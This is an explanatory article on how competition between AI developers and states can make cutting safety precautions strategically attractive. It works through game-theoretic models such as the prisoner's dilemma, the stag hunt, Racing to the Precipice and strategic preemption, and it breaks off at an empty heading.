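# How competition makes risky AI development strategically attractive

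## What does it mean to say that rivalry causes a safety failure?

In an AI race, several companies or states ("developers") build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), each trying to get ahead of the others or at least not to fall behind. Many people who study AI policy worry that this competition makes the technology more dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, describes the hazard as competing developers moving so fast that they become more likely to release "unsafe and error-prone systems". A bad enough failure would hurt the developer too, so its willingness to run the risk needs explaining.

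When a safety failure occurs, the developer may have underestimated the risk, or it may have judged the risk correctly and found it worth taking because a rival would otherwise have got there first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) allows for both explanations. Neural networks, the trained systems behind modern AI, are hard to interpret, so a company can be over-confident about its product and spend too little on making it safe. But the paper's main argument is that competition can reduce safety spending even in companies that would prefer to be more careful.

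People can judge a large risk of disaster correctly and still accept it because they think the alternative is worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats an argument of this kind by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". They argue that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. This is a conjecture about how officials might reason. The expert study includes another conjecture, a comment predicting that firms will release models they themselves expect to do great harm.

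### Two tests

If the developer would have acted differently had it known the true risk, that points to misjudgment as the explanation, and if it would have acted differently without rivals, that points to rivalry.

The answers are not always this clear. Suppose that skipping a set of safety tests saves a developer time worth 8 units of profit if a rival is close behind, but only 2 if there is no rival. A catastrophe, meaning a failure bad enough to destroy what the developers were competing for, would cost this developer 100 units. If skipping the tests raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 5 units. The developer skips the tests whenever the time saved is worth more than the loss it expects. In every row below, the developer has a rival, believes the figure in the second column, and skips the tests.

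| True added risk | What the developer believes | If it knew the true risk | If it had no rivals | If both changed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | skips | tests | tests | rivalry |
| 12% | 1% | tests | skips | tests | misjudgment |
| 12% | 5% | tests | tests | tests | both, and each is necessary |
| 5% | 1% | skips | skips | tests | both, and each is sufficient |
| 1% | 1% | skips | skips | skips | neither |

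A developer that believes a 12% risk is only 5% skips the tests because of both its error and its rival, and would run them if either were removed. The harder case is a developer that believes a 5% risk is only 1%. With a correct estimate it would still skip the tests because of the rival, and without the rival it would still skip them because it thinks the danger is tiny. An investigator who only checked whether removing each cause separately would change the decision would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

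The two causes can also reinforce each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists less evaluation as a possible effect of competition, and a developer that evaluates less knows less about what it is releasing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to a growing number of stories about leading AI firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. In such cases, the developer lacks information because it is in a hurry. The resulting failure still looks like misjudgment, since better information might well have changed the decision. The second question then has to be asked about the earlier decision on testing: would the developer have measured the risk properly without rivals close behind?

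The remaining developer correctly puts the risk at 1% and skips the tests anyway, because the figure of 100 counts only its own loss. If a catastrophe would cause everybody else a loss of 5,000, skipping the tests imposes an average loss of 50 on other people, which the developer does not bear. Economists call this an externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) gives the traditional example of a polluter that weighs its own costs and profits but ignores the harm to its neighbours, and therefore produces too much. Askell and colleagues observe that biased AI software for pre-trial risk assessment is more likely to harm the accused than the institutions that buy it. They add that a company can lose no more than it is able to pay, which gives it a reason to underweight the worst outcomes. A developer's hazard externality is the part of the danger it creates that others bear. This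 externality exists with or without rivals, so carelessness in a crowded industry is not by itself evidence that competition caused it.

### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

In the numbers above, the rival's behavior is fixed. In reality the rival makes choices too, so we need game theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts it with decision theory, which treats outcomes as "moves of nature", while game theory deals with outcomes that depend on what other reasoning agents decide. A developer that misjudges risk makes a mistake about nature. Even without such a mistake, it can end up with an outcome it doesn't want because of what others do.

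A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, taking probabilities into account. It can reflect money, but also things like being the winner or feeling guilty. The argument from rivalry therefore does not depend on developers being greedy. Askell and colleagues often treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but they call this a kind of worst case and say they do not find it plausible.

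A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best reply to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. The encyclopedia illustrates both ideas with two hunters who can catch a deer only together. Sharing the deer is worth 2 to each. Either hunter can leave to catch a hare, worth 1, but a hunter who stays when the other leaves gets nothing. Each hunter's best reply is therefore to do whatever the other does. This game, called the stag hunt, has two equilibria, one where both stay and one where both leave, and the hunters can get stuck in the second, which is worse for both, merely because they do not trust each other.

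Now suppose a hunter who deserts a loyal partner gets 3, and the other payoffs stay the same. Deserting becomes the best choice whatever the partner does, so both hunters desert and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by staying. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, and it shows that an equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

Writers on AI often speak more loosely of a "collective action problem". Askell and colleagues use the term for a situation in which all would do better by cooperating but each believes it is in its interest not to. They deliberately weaken an older definition, which requires that refusing to cooperate be in a player's interest "regardless of what others do". Theirs requires only that it be in the player's interest given what that player expects of the others. It therefore covers stag hunts in which the players distrust each other, as well as prisoner's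 dilemmas. The difference matters in practice because reassurance about a rival's caution can persuade a developer in a stag hunt to be cautious too, but not one in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Speed, safety and the value of being first

Rivalry causes a safety failure only if precautions put a company at a disadvantage in the race. Askell and colleagues argue that a company spends on safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. If coming first is worth more than coming second, rivals make speed more valuable, so the company spends less on safety. When one company cuts its precautions to move up the ranking, the others expect to finish lower and have a reason to cut theirs. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman developed a formal model of this race to the bottom.

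All this depends on a first-mover advantage, the extra value of arriving before rivals. A company that is early can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it costly for customers to switch, and secure hardware, data and talent while they are still available. But Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, also list several advantages of being late, including free-riding on the pioneer's investment and waiting until uncertainty about the technology and its market has cleared. Askell and colleagues concede that AI may offer no first-mover advantage, and present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. Their analysis also applies to a race that never ends, because trying to stay ahead would create the same pressure, provided that leading is worth something and nobody's lead is yet secure.

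More recent work gives some reason to doubt the size of the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports the argument that catching up with the most advanced systems is easier than advancing them, partly because followers can use the leader's models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions whether early leads last, since efficiency gains let competitors reach the frontier with far fewer resources. Even if both are right, a developer acts on the advantage it expects. A developer that races for a lasting lead it could never have had is also misjudging something, in this case the prize rather than the danger, so the test about correct information should cover both.

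Not all safety work slows a developer down. As Askell and colleagues note, the argument requires only that safety work add less to speed than other uses of the same resources. A test might uncover a fault that would also have made the product fail for paying customers. A developer in a hurry wants that test as much as anyone does, so there is little or no trade-off. Competition may even increase this kind of work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues more generally that racing can produce too much or too little safety research, depending on how the returns to that research compare with those of other research. It still criticises the leading AI companies for neglecting forward-looking work on unlikely catastrophes.

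So the trade-off applies much more to some precautions than to others. It is sharpest for precautions in which customers see no benefit or a loss. Askell and colleagues mention a speed limit on self-driving cars, which makes them safer but less useful, and a refusal to build certain kinds of facial recognition, which gives up all the revenue from them. Another example is delaying a release until there is good enough evidence that it is safe.

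### From patent races to structural causes

Economists were studying races long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In a patent race, several firms pursue the same invention and only the first to reach it gets the reward. Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, modelled this with identical firms that each pay a sum *x* at the start. The payment buys a rate of success *h(x)*, and when somebody does succeed, the chance that it is firm 1 is

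*h(x₁)* / (*h(x₁)* + *h(x₂)* + … + *h(xₙ)*).

When a firm spends more on research, it raises its own chance of winning and lowers everyone else's. It ignores the harm to its rivals, which is an externality, so each firm spends more than is best for society. Adding firms brings the invention forward, although each firm spends less. *Market structure and innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption by letting firms pay as they go until one wins. Each firm then spends more when it has more rivals. Even in these simple models, whether a new competitor makes existing firms spend more depends on how they pay for their research.

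In models of patent races, the harm is waste, chiefly duplicated effort, rather than danger to the public. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, even found that a market may produce "excessively fast research with insufficient risk-taking", where the risks are research bets that might not pay off. The economics blog IPdigIT (2014) adds that this literature is mainly theoretical, in part because real patent races are hard to identify, since firms file patents for many reasons besides beating a rival. Models of AI races keep the prize for coming first and add a danger that grows with haste. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, trace AI race models back to patent race models and build the trade-off between speed and safety into their own game, where an unsafe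 move advances a player 1.5 steps and a safe move advances it 1.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) brought a broader version of this idea into AI policy. Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which people use it unethically. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a "structural perspective", which means asking how a situation shapes the incentives of the people in it. Their example is the European railways of 1914. On one disputed account, the railways' interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. They argue that in many such situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the level of risk much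 as it was, so it may be more useful to ask what made the situation dangerous than what triggered the harm.

They apply this in two directions. AI can change the situation that decision-makers face, for instance by making a country's nuclear forces easier to find. An existing situation, such as rivalry between developers, can also change decisions about AI. Structural causes include more than rivalry, though. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* defines them as incentives that make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do harm, and its examples include the requirement to publish, which spreads models that others can misuse. It also treats structure as a way of looking at a risk rather than a separate category, so an accident can have structural causes.

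Researchers disagree about whether to call such cases accidents. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that "a known side-effect is not an accident". The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* uses two more helpful terms from law, recklessness and negligence. Recklessness is going ahead despite a known chance of harm, and negligence is missing a chance of harm that one should have known about. These roughly correspond to the two explanations of a safety failure, and neither excuses the developer.

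Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example from AI shows how hard it can be to tell whether rivalry caused a safety failure. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. By their account, the car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Uber, however, said it wanted to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). The US National Transportation Safety Board named a human operator who was looking at a phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk among the contributing factors. Poor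 risk assessment suggests misjudgment. Fear of the chief executive is an incentive, but it can exist in a company with no competitors. Attributing the crash to rivalry would require evidence that the engineers would have left the emergency braking on if no other company had been building self-driving cars.

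## Why would a developer that knows the risk still take it?

In the Uber case, misjudgment and rivalry are hard to separate because outsiders cannot see what the engineers believed. A mathematical model avoids this problem because we can assume that every developer knows the risk exactly, then work out whether they would still take it.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two equally capable developers are racing to build the first advanced AI. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful, keeping all its precautions, or fast, dropping some of them. If only one is fast, it wins; otherwise, each has an even chance of winning. Careful developers add no danger, but each fast developer adds an independent chance *r* of catastrophe, so two fast developers avoid catastrophe with probability (1 − *r*)².

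The payoffs here come from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Winning safely is worth 1 to a developer, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both developers. A safe win by the rival is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the developer's enmity towards the rival. A developer with an enmity of 0 does not mind which of them wins safely, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a safe win by the rival as bad as a catastrophe. Enmity need not involve dislike. For example, a company that would go bankrupt if it came second has a high *e* even if it is on friendly terms with its rival.

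Two careful developers each win half the time, so each has an expected payoff of ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − *e*), or 1 − *e*/2. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| The developer is | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| careful | 1 − *e*/2 | (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*) |
| fast | 1 − *r* | (1 − *r*)²(1 − *e*/2) |

If its rival is careful, a developer does best by being fast when 1 − *r* is greater than 1 − *e*/2, that is, when *r* is less than *e*/2.

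Against a fast rival, being fast is the best reply when (1 − *r*)²(1 − *e*/2) is greater than (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*). Both sides contain the factor 1 − *r*, the chance that the rival's own haste does no harm. The developer has no influence over that, so it divides out and leaves

(1 − *r*)(1 − *e*/2) > 1 − *e*,

which holds when *r* is below *e*/(2 − *e*).

With an enmity of 0.5, the two limits are 25% and 33%. Here are the payoffs for one value of *r* below both limits, one between them and one above both.

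| Added risk *r* | Both careful | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast | Chance of catastrophe if both are fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 19% |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 51% |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 64% |

When the risk is 10%, a developer does better by being fast whatever its rival does. Both are therefore fast and get 0.61 each, although each would get 0.75 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is 30%, each developer does best by copying the other, as in the stag hunt. When it is 40%, a developer does better by being careful even if its rival is fast.

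A developer will accept more risk when its rival is already creating some, because it has less to lose. Against a careful rival, speed turns an even chance of winning into a certain win, and against a fast one it turns a certain loss into an even chance. Either change is worth *e*/2, or 0.25 here, as long as the rival's haste does no harm. A certain win is worth 1, so a 25% risk of losing it cancels the gain. An even chance of winning is worth only 0.75, so the risk has to reach a third to cancel the same gain.

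At every value of *r* above zero, both developers would rather both be careful than both be fast, because hurrying together adds danger without changing their odds of winning. Yet if *r* is just under 25%, two developers that know this will both be fast, and together they will create an almost 44% chance of catastrophe. Without a rival, each would be choosing between a payoff of 1 for being careful and 1 − *r* for being fast, and would be careful however small the risk. Rivalry alone is therefore the cause by the two tests of causation, since neither developer has misjudged anything that correct information could fix, but removing the rival would make the other careful.

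The result depends heavily on enmity. At *e* = 0, neither developer ever has a reason to be fast. At *e* = 0.2, being fast stops being worthwhile at a risk of 10% or 11%, depending on the rival's choice. At *e* = 1, being fast is the best reply to a careful rival up to a risk of 50%, and to a fast rival at any risk short of certain disaster. This is because a careful developer facing a fast one is sure to get 0 at that level of enmity, so even a tiny chance of winning safely is better.

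### Racing to the precipice

More than two developers are building AI, and each can cut its precautions by a little or a lot. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, *n* teams each choose a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each team also has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with all values equally likely. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

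The number *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 0.1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by giving up a tenth of full safety. If *µ* is 10, cutting precautions seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about what the teams know: nobody's capability, not even their own; only their own; or everybody's. They argue that AI researchers were close to the first case in 2013. The researchers knew what money and talent they had, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

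When teams have no information, they are all in the same position, so in the symmetric equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its score rises by *ε*, which changes the result only if the best of the other teams was ahead by less than *ε*. The chance of this is about *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and an equally safe rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The expected gain from the cut is therefore about *εse*/*µ*.

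The cost arises if the team would have won anyway. It then runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster for no benefit, and since it wins with probability 1/*n*, the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, and so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If *µ*/(*en*) is above 1, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise they choose a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), and the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). When *e* and *µ* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% risk, while five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80% risk.

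The derivation also shows why more teams make the race more dangerous in this model. A team gains the same amount from a small cut in safety however many rivals it has, but the harm it expects to suffer from that cut falls as teams are added. This is because the model assumes that a losing team's recklessness harms nobody, and one team among five expects to lose four times out of five.

**Private information.** A team that knows only its own capability *c* beats all the others with probability (*c*/*µ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing gain and loss as before gives *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. When *e* = 1, this is *c*/*n*. With two teams and *µ* = 1, the strongest possible team chooses *s* = 0.5, the same as every team chooses when none knows any team's capability, including its own. All weaker teams choose less. The average risk rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

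**Public information.** If every team's capability is known, the strongest team always wins, but it has to keep its safety level low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking it. That level is *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is the gap in capability between the two teams and *e* is the enmity. If the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake, but it would have one if the leader chose a higher safety level. The average gap is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so for *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1 the risk is again 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

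The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for *µ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The paper's best-known conclusion is that information makes the race more dangerous, and complete ignorance is safest in every row. It is less clear whether public information is more dangerous than private information. Public information is safer at an enmity of 0.5, but with two teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2, the risk is 42% with public information and 33% with private. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* traces the harm from public information to races in which a small lead is very likely to win.

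Adding teams can also reduce the danger. When teams know only their own capability, enmity is 0.5 and *µ* is 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only teams of low capability take risks under these conditions, and such a team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real developers, so these percentages show what raises or lowers the risk rather than how large it is. They also depend on several assumptions, some of which are easy to vary.

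The model assumes that safety slows a team down, with each unit of safety lowering its score by one unit. If each unit lowered the score by only half a unit, the same derivation would give *s* = 2*µ*/(*en*). In the example with no information and an enmity of 1, the risk would fall from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five. Research that makes precautions quicker to apply would therefore reduce the danger even if the teams remained as hostile as before.

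The model also has exactly one winner, and any lead in score is enough to win, so a small cut in safety is valuable to teams with close scores. If several developers could succeed side by side, each would lose less by coming second, which corresponds to a lower *e* in the model.

The assumption that only the winner's safety matters also has a large effect. Suppose instead that each team's haste adds a separate danger, as in the two-developer game. A team that expects to lose then still has a reason to be careful, because its own system could ruin an outcome it values. With no information, five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the equilibrium safety level rises from 0.4 to full safety. At an enmity of 1, the teams are no more careful than before, because a loser has nothing left to protect. But more systems can now fail, so the total risk for two teams rises from 50% to 75%.

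Finally, each team in the model chooses how careful to be only once, so no team can see a rival being careful and respond in kind. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same equilibrium through a gradual race to the bottom, but the model leaves out the steps of such a race.

### When a shared catastrophe cancels out

In the two-developer game, a large enough risk makes both developers careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that making a catastrophe worse may not deter anyone. Two rivals are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The value *V* of such a system changes over time, and either rival can deploy one at a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe. The one that deployed it, the leader, then gets a share 1 − *S* of the value,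 and the follower gets *S*. If the system is not safe, each loses *D*. The expected payoffs are:

leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A player faces the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, whether it leads or follows, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect which option is better. If the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*.

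Suppose deployment lowers the leader's payoff by 1, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe lowers each player's payoff by 10. Leading beats following when *V* is above 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is above 12. Tan calls the range from 2 to 12 the "suicide region". At *V* = 6, for example, the leader expects 3 − 5 − 1 = −3 and the follower expects −5. The leader expects to lose by deploying, but would expect to lose more by letting the rival deploy first. If a catastrophe lowers each payoff by 100 instead of 10, the leader at *V* = 6 expects −48 and the follower −50. The difference is still 2, and the suicide region now runs from 2 to 102.

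The algebra behind the cancellation is correct, but the assumptions are much more demanding. (Tan's condition for the region to exist does not follow from the two thresholds. If the loser gets nothing, the region exists for any *D* above zero.) The follower's payoff is what the player gets when the rival deploys at that moment with a system exactly as likely to be safe. The player is therefore choosing who deploys now, and cannot choose for nobody to deploy yet.

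If the rival cannot deploy yet, holding back is worth at least 0 for the time being, which is better than −3. Tan accepts this, and expects that a leader will "step off the ledge" and put safety first if it can verify that its rival cannot deploy. The paper contrasts this situation with nuclear deterrence, and the two differ only in what happens to a player that holds back. Tan assumes that a side that does not launch a nuclear strike survives, and gives waiting a value of 0. The threshold for striking is then (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, which rises with *D* and equals 12 in the example.

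Tan defends the assumption by saying that the AGI race is already under way, so a player should take its rival's acceleration as given. Tan also uses this to explain the disagreement with Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. They model players who have not yet started racing. However, Tan's model assumes that the rival will deploy today, which does not follow from being in a race.

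The cancellation also fails if the two systems are not equally safe. Tan analyses a developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. The advantage of going first then includes an extra term, *D* times the difference between the two probabilities of safety, so a worse catastrophe makes this developer hurry more. But the same term can also favour waiting. In Tan's model, *π* rises with time spent on safety research, so if holding back meant that the rival deployed slightly later, the rival's system would be slightly safer. With *D* = 100 and *V* = 6, an improvement from 50% to 52% would be enough to wipe out the advantage of going first. With *D* = 1,000, an improvement of 0.2 percentage points would be enough. The larger the catastrophe, the smaller the delay that would make waiting worthwhile, which is close to the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

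Even if the assumptions hold exactly, only the size of the catastrophe cancels out. Its probability still matters, because a developer cannot collect the prize if its system fails. If *π* falls from 50% to 10%, the threshold for going first rises from 2 to 10. Tan predicts that "warning shots", smaller disasters that precede a catastrophe, will not slow the race because they leave the winner's prize intact. That follows if developers learn from a warning shot that failure would be worse than they thought. If they learn that failure is more likely, then under the model they should wait for a larger prize.

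A small change to the two-developer game produces the same cancellation. Let the danger come only from the winner's system, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Two fast developers then avoid catastrophe with probability 1 − *r*, and being fast is the best reply to a fast rival when

(1 − *r*)(1 − *e*/2) > (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*).

If a developer expects its rival to be fast, it does better by being fast too, at any risk below 100%, provided there is some enmity. Someone will build an unsafe system either way, the danger is the same whoever does, and the developer would rather be the one to win. Against a careful rival, being fast is better only when the risk, *r*, is below half the enmity, *e*/2. With an enmity of 0.5, for example, mutual care remains an equilibrium when the risk is above 25%. The prospect of a shared catastrophe can therefore deter a developer only if it expects its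 rival to hold back.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies the suicide region to the United States and China. It asserts that both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. The algebra provides no evidence for this claim about what officials believe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents a model in which firms race for a prize of negative expected value only once the market is big enough.

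If the first failure would be survivable, a firm may gain by waiting to learn from its rivals' experiments, a benefit that Tan's model leaves out. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, but that the chance to learn from rivals can also make them wait too long. Nobody could learn from a catastrophe that destroyed everyone's prospects, so this reason to wait applies mainly to smaller accidents.

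Whether the risk of a shared catastrophe deters a developer thus depends on whether the developer can reduce that risk by holding back. Two recent models by Fudenberg and Koh make different assumptions about this. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a disaster would end both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends on the more advanced firm's technology. A firm that stops cannot start again, and if it stops alone, the danger continues because its rival carries on. When the risk is high relative to the profit from further development, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does.

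In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and there is danger only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of it. A leader that slows down can therefore reduce the danger on its own, at least until its rival catches up, so the risk no longer cancels out, even though a disaster still ends both firms' profits. The equilibria fall into the same three ranges of risk as in the two-developer game. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Pacing means that the firms hold their capabilities back to let safety research keep up. When the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium, but unconditional racing is not.

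In the two-developer game, developers gain nothing when both race, so they both regret the race even when the risk is small. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that profits grow when both firms advance together. At low risk, each firm then earns more if both race than if both pace, even after allowing for the chance of disaster. The firms would not want such a race stopped, but the public might, because the model counts only the firms' own losses from a disaster.

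## When does one developer's caution depend on its rival's?

A developer practises conditional restraint if it is careful only as long as its rivals are, or as long as it believes they are. This makes sense in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, or in a game where racing is so dangerous that a developer should hold back even if its rival races. So people who disagree about which game the AI race resembles also disagree about what an agreement between rivals could achieve.

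### Which game is it?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries, most obviously the United States and China. Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. Only one of them will build AGI. That country gets a benefit, *A*, and the other gets a smaller one, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss, *c*, when AGI arrives.

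If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from ½ to 1 − *x*. The expected gain is (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the cost is *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the cost and a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, the gain is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 2 and a stag hunt if it is above 2.

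| Shared cost | Both at baseline | Accelerating alone | Left behind | Both accelerate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | stag hunt |

Despite its title, the RAND paper allows for both games. In its model, however, a country never holds back while its rival accelerates. Both countries bear the whole of *c* as soon as one of them accelerates, so the second can join in and restore its even chance of winning without increasing *c*. In the earlier two-developer game, each fast developer added its own danger, so a high enough risk made each developer careful whatever the other did.

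Critics such as the AI researcher Katja Grace have long denied that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) does so by disputing the payoff from racing alone. Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. They argue that a rival that expects to lose permanently would then have reason to attack the project's data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. They add that a system able to defeat a nuclear power would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control, and that even under control it would give a few people enough power at home to endanger democracy. They conclude that states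 prefer mutual restraint to a race and will race only if they expect others to. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

The argument shows that the prize and the danger grow together, since both come from the power of the system, but not that the danger is larger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, yet which game the states are playing depends on it. Suppose a state values winning at 1, a world in which nobody builds ASI at 0, and a catastrophe at −9. Racing alone with a 10% risk of catastrophe is then worth 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the state would race against a rival that holds back only if the risk were below 10%. If it valued a catastrophe at −99, the threshold would be 1%. Two governments that agree on the risk could therefore still be playing different games, because they value a catastrophe differently.

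The threat of attack can also encourage either restraint or rivalry. Katzke and Futerman treat it as a cost of racing, and so as a reason for restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, reaches nearly the opposite result. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

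Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a moratorium to serve a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if it paused there is none. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on *σ*, the degree of uncertainty in the contest. For two equally capable states, their formulas reduce to these:

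mutual pausing is an equilibrium if *C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))/0.3 − 1

mutual racing is an equilibrium if *C* ≤ 0.85*W*(e^*B* − 1)/0.3 − 1

Here *B* is 0.15/*σ*, the boost a state gets from racing. The three settings that Roussel and colleagues plot give the following limits.

| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty *σ* | Pausing is an equilibrium from *C* = | Racing is an equilibrium up to *C* = |
|---|---|---|---|
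| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, losing safely is 1 unit worse than winning. A catastrophe has to be at least 2.6 units worse than winning before a mutual pause can hold, and almost 10 units worse before a state would pause while its rival raced. Between those values the states are in a stag hunt, where each is willing to pause only if it expects the other to pause too. A smaller winner's advantage and more uncertainty both make restraint easier. If one state is well ahead, it is also possible for the leader to pause while the follower races.

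Whether a state could pause alone depends on what "pause" means. In the formulas, somebody always builds ASI, and a state that pauses can still win, with no risk. That is closer to careful development than to a moratorium, under which a state would give up its chance of winning while the ban lasted. Roussel and colleagues also describe *σ* as doubt about whether ASI is possible, although mathematically it only weakens the link between speed and victory. They concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but cite opinion polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes as signs that losing control is coming to be seen as worse. The polls show that people are worried, but not how a government would trade a risk of catastrophe against a risk of defeat, which the model needs.

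### Restraint when rivals can respond

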